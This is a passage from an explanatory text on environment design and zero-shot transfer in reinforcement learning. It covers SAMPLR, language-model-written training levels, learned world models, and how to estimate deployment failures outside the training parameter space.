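SAMPLR needs information that most designers lack. *Unsupervised Environment Design for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* argues that designers can rarely separate the facts that affect the best policy from those that don't, or know their true odds. Jiang and colleagues used a second simulator that calculated the exact odds at every step, so the experiment doesn't show how well SAMPLR would work with estimated odds.

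Relying on the odds can also make the agent perform worse if they are wrong. In the coin game, always guessing heads beats following the detector only if heads come up more than 80 percent of the time. If the coin were fair, the corrected agent would be right half the time, and the agent that follows the detector would be right 80 percent of the time. Redrawing can only choose among possibilities already in Θ. Jiang and colleagues assume that training can produce every setting that occurs in deployment, and note that the policy may be suboptimal where this assumption fails.

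### Levels written by a model

A designer can ask a language model to write new levels as programs, which removes the need to list parameters. In OMNI-EPIC (2024), the language model writes the scene and reward function for each task, and a model also checks whether the task is interestingly different from earlier ones. In Eurekaverse (2024), a language model writes terrain for a four-legged robot and revises it based on the robot's performance. Another approach is to learn the simulator itself. Genie (2024) is a world model, a network trained on video to generate scenes a player can control. Matthews and colleagues suggest that agents may eventually train entirely inside such models, with only computing power limiting the amount of experience.

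Generating environments with a language model is attractive because the designer no longer has to think of every variation. Its training text describes locked doors, ice and fog, so the model could include them without anyone making them parameters. It might also supply variations in which pursuing a proxy goal no longer achieves the intended one, such as a level with the coin in the middle.

A generated program can contain mistakes that a hand-built simulator would not, such as a faulty reward function. In a learned world, a car might stop on ice as quickly as on a dry road because the network was trained on too few videos of skidding. A curriculum that searches for high regret could make this worse. If an error lets some policy earn an impossibly high return on a level, every other policy appears to have high regret there, so the curriculum would keep selecting that level.

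Transfer is also harder to measure when a language model writes the training levels as programs. In the maze, counting blocks shows whether a test level lies inside Θ, but no similar check covers everything a language model might write. A researcher could withhold a feature, for example by discarding every generated program with a slippery surface, and then test the agent on ice. Without such a control, an agent that succeeds on an unfamiliar level may have generalized, or the model may have already written a very similar level.

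### How wide is wide enough?

None of these methods removes the boundary of the parameter space. XLand has objects in four shapes, and Kinetix has no liquids, cloth or third dimension. DRED can only recombine what its examples contain, and a language model is limited by what it tends to generate and what the simulator can run. All of these methods also fix in advance what the agent can sense and do. A robot without a temperature sensor can't learn to notice that a surface is hot, however many levels it trains on.

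A robot's designer may not need to remove the boundary of the parameter space if the robot rarely crosses it. The results from the large spaces partly support this, because many of the clearest failures happened inside the boundary. AdA could have encountered Spacer Tool in training, and the Kinetix generator could have produced the large levels that its agents failed. Widening the space would not have helped with either, and might have left the agents with even less practice on them.

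Whether a wide boundary is enough also depends on how much damage the agent's failures outside it do. Suppose an agent loses 0.05 of the possible return on an average level inside Θ, and one deployment level in a thousand lies outside, where it loses everything. Levels outside Θ account for about 2 percent of its total loss, so the designer would do better to work on the levels inside. But if each failure outside Θ does a thousand times as much damage, as when a car hits a pedestrian, levels outside Θ account for about 95 percent of the total.

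Fine-tuning can help when the agent can practice on the new level. Stooke and colleagues found that 100 million more steps on a new XLand task, about half an hour of computing, could greatly improve performance, while training from scratch often failed completely. This works for a simulated game or a robot in a test hall, but a car that hits black ice for the first time in traffic has no chance to practice.

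The designer also has to know how often deployment levels fall outside Θ, and the only direct evidence is a sample of real cases. If a designer checks 512 random deployment levels and all of them lie inside Θ, the share outside could still be as high as 0.6 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that the share is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 levels with no exceptions, and the estimate would hold only while conditions stayed the same.
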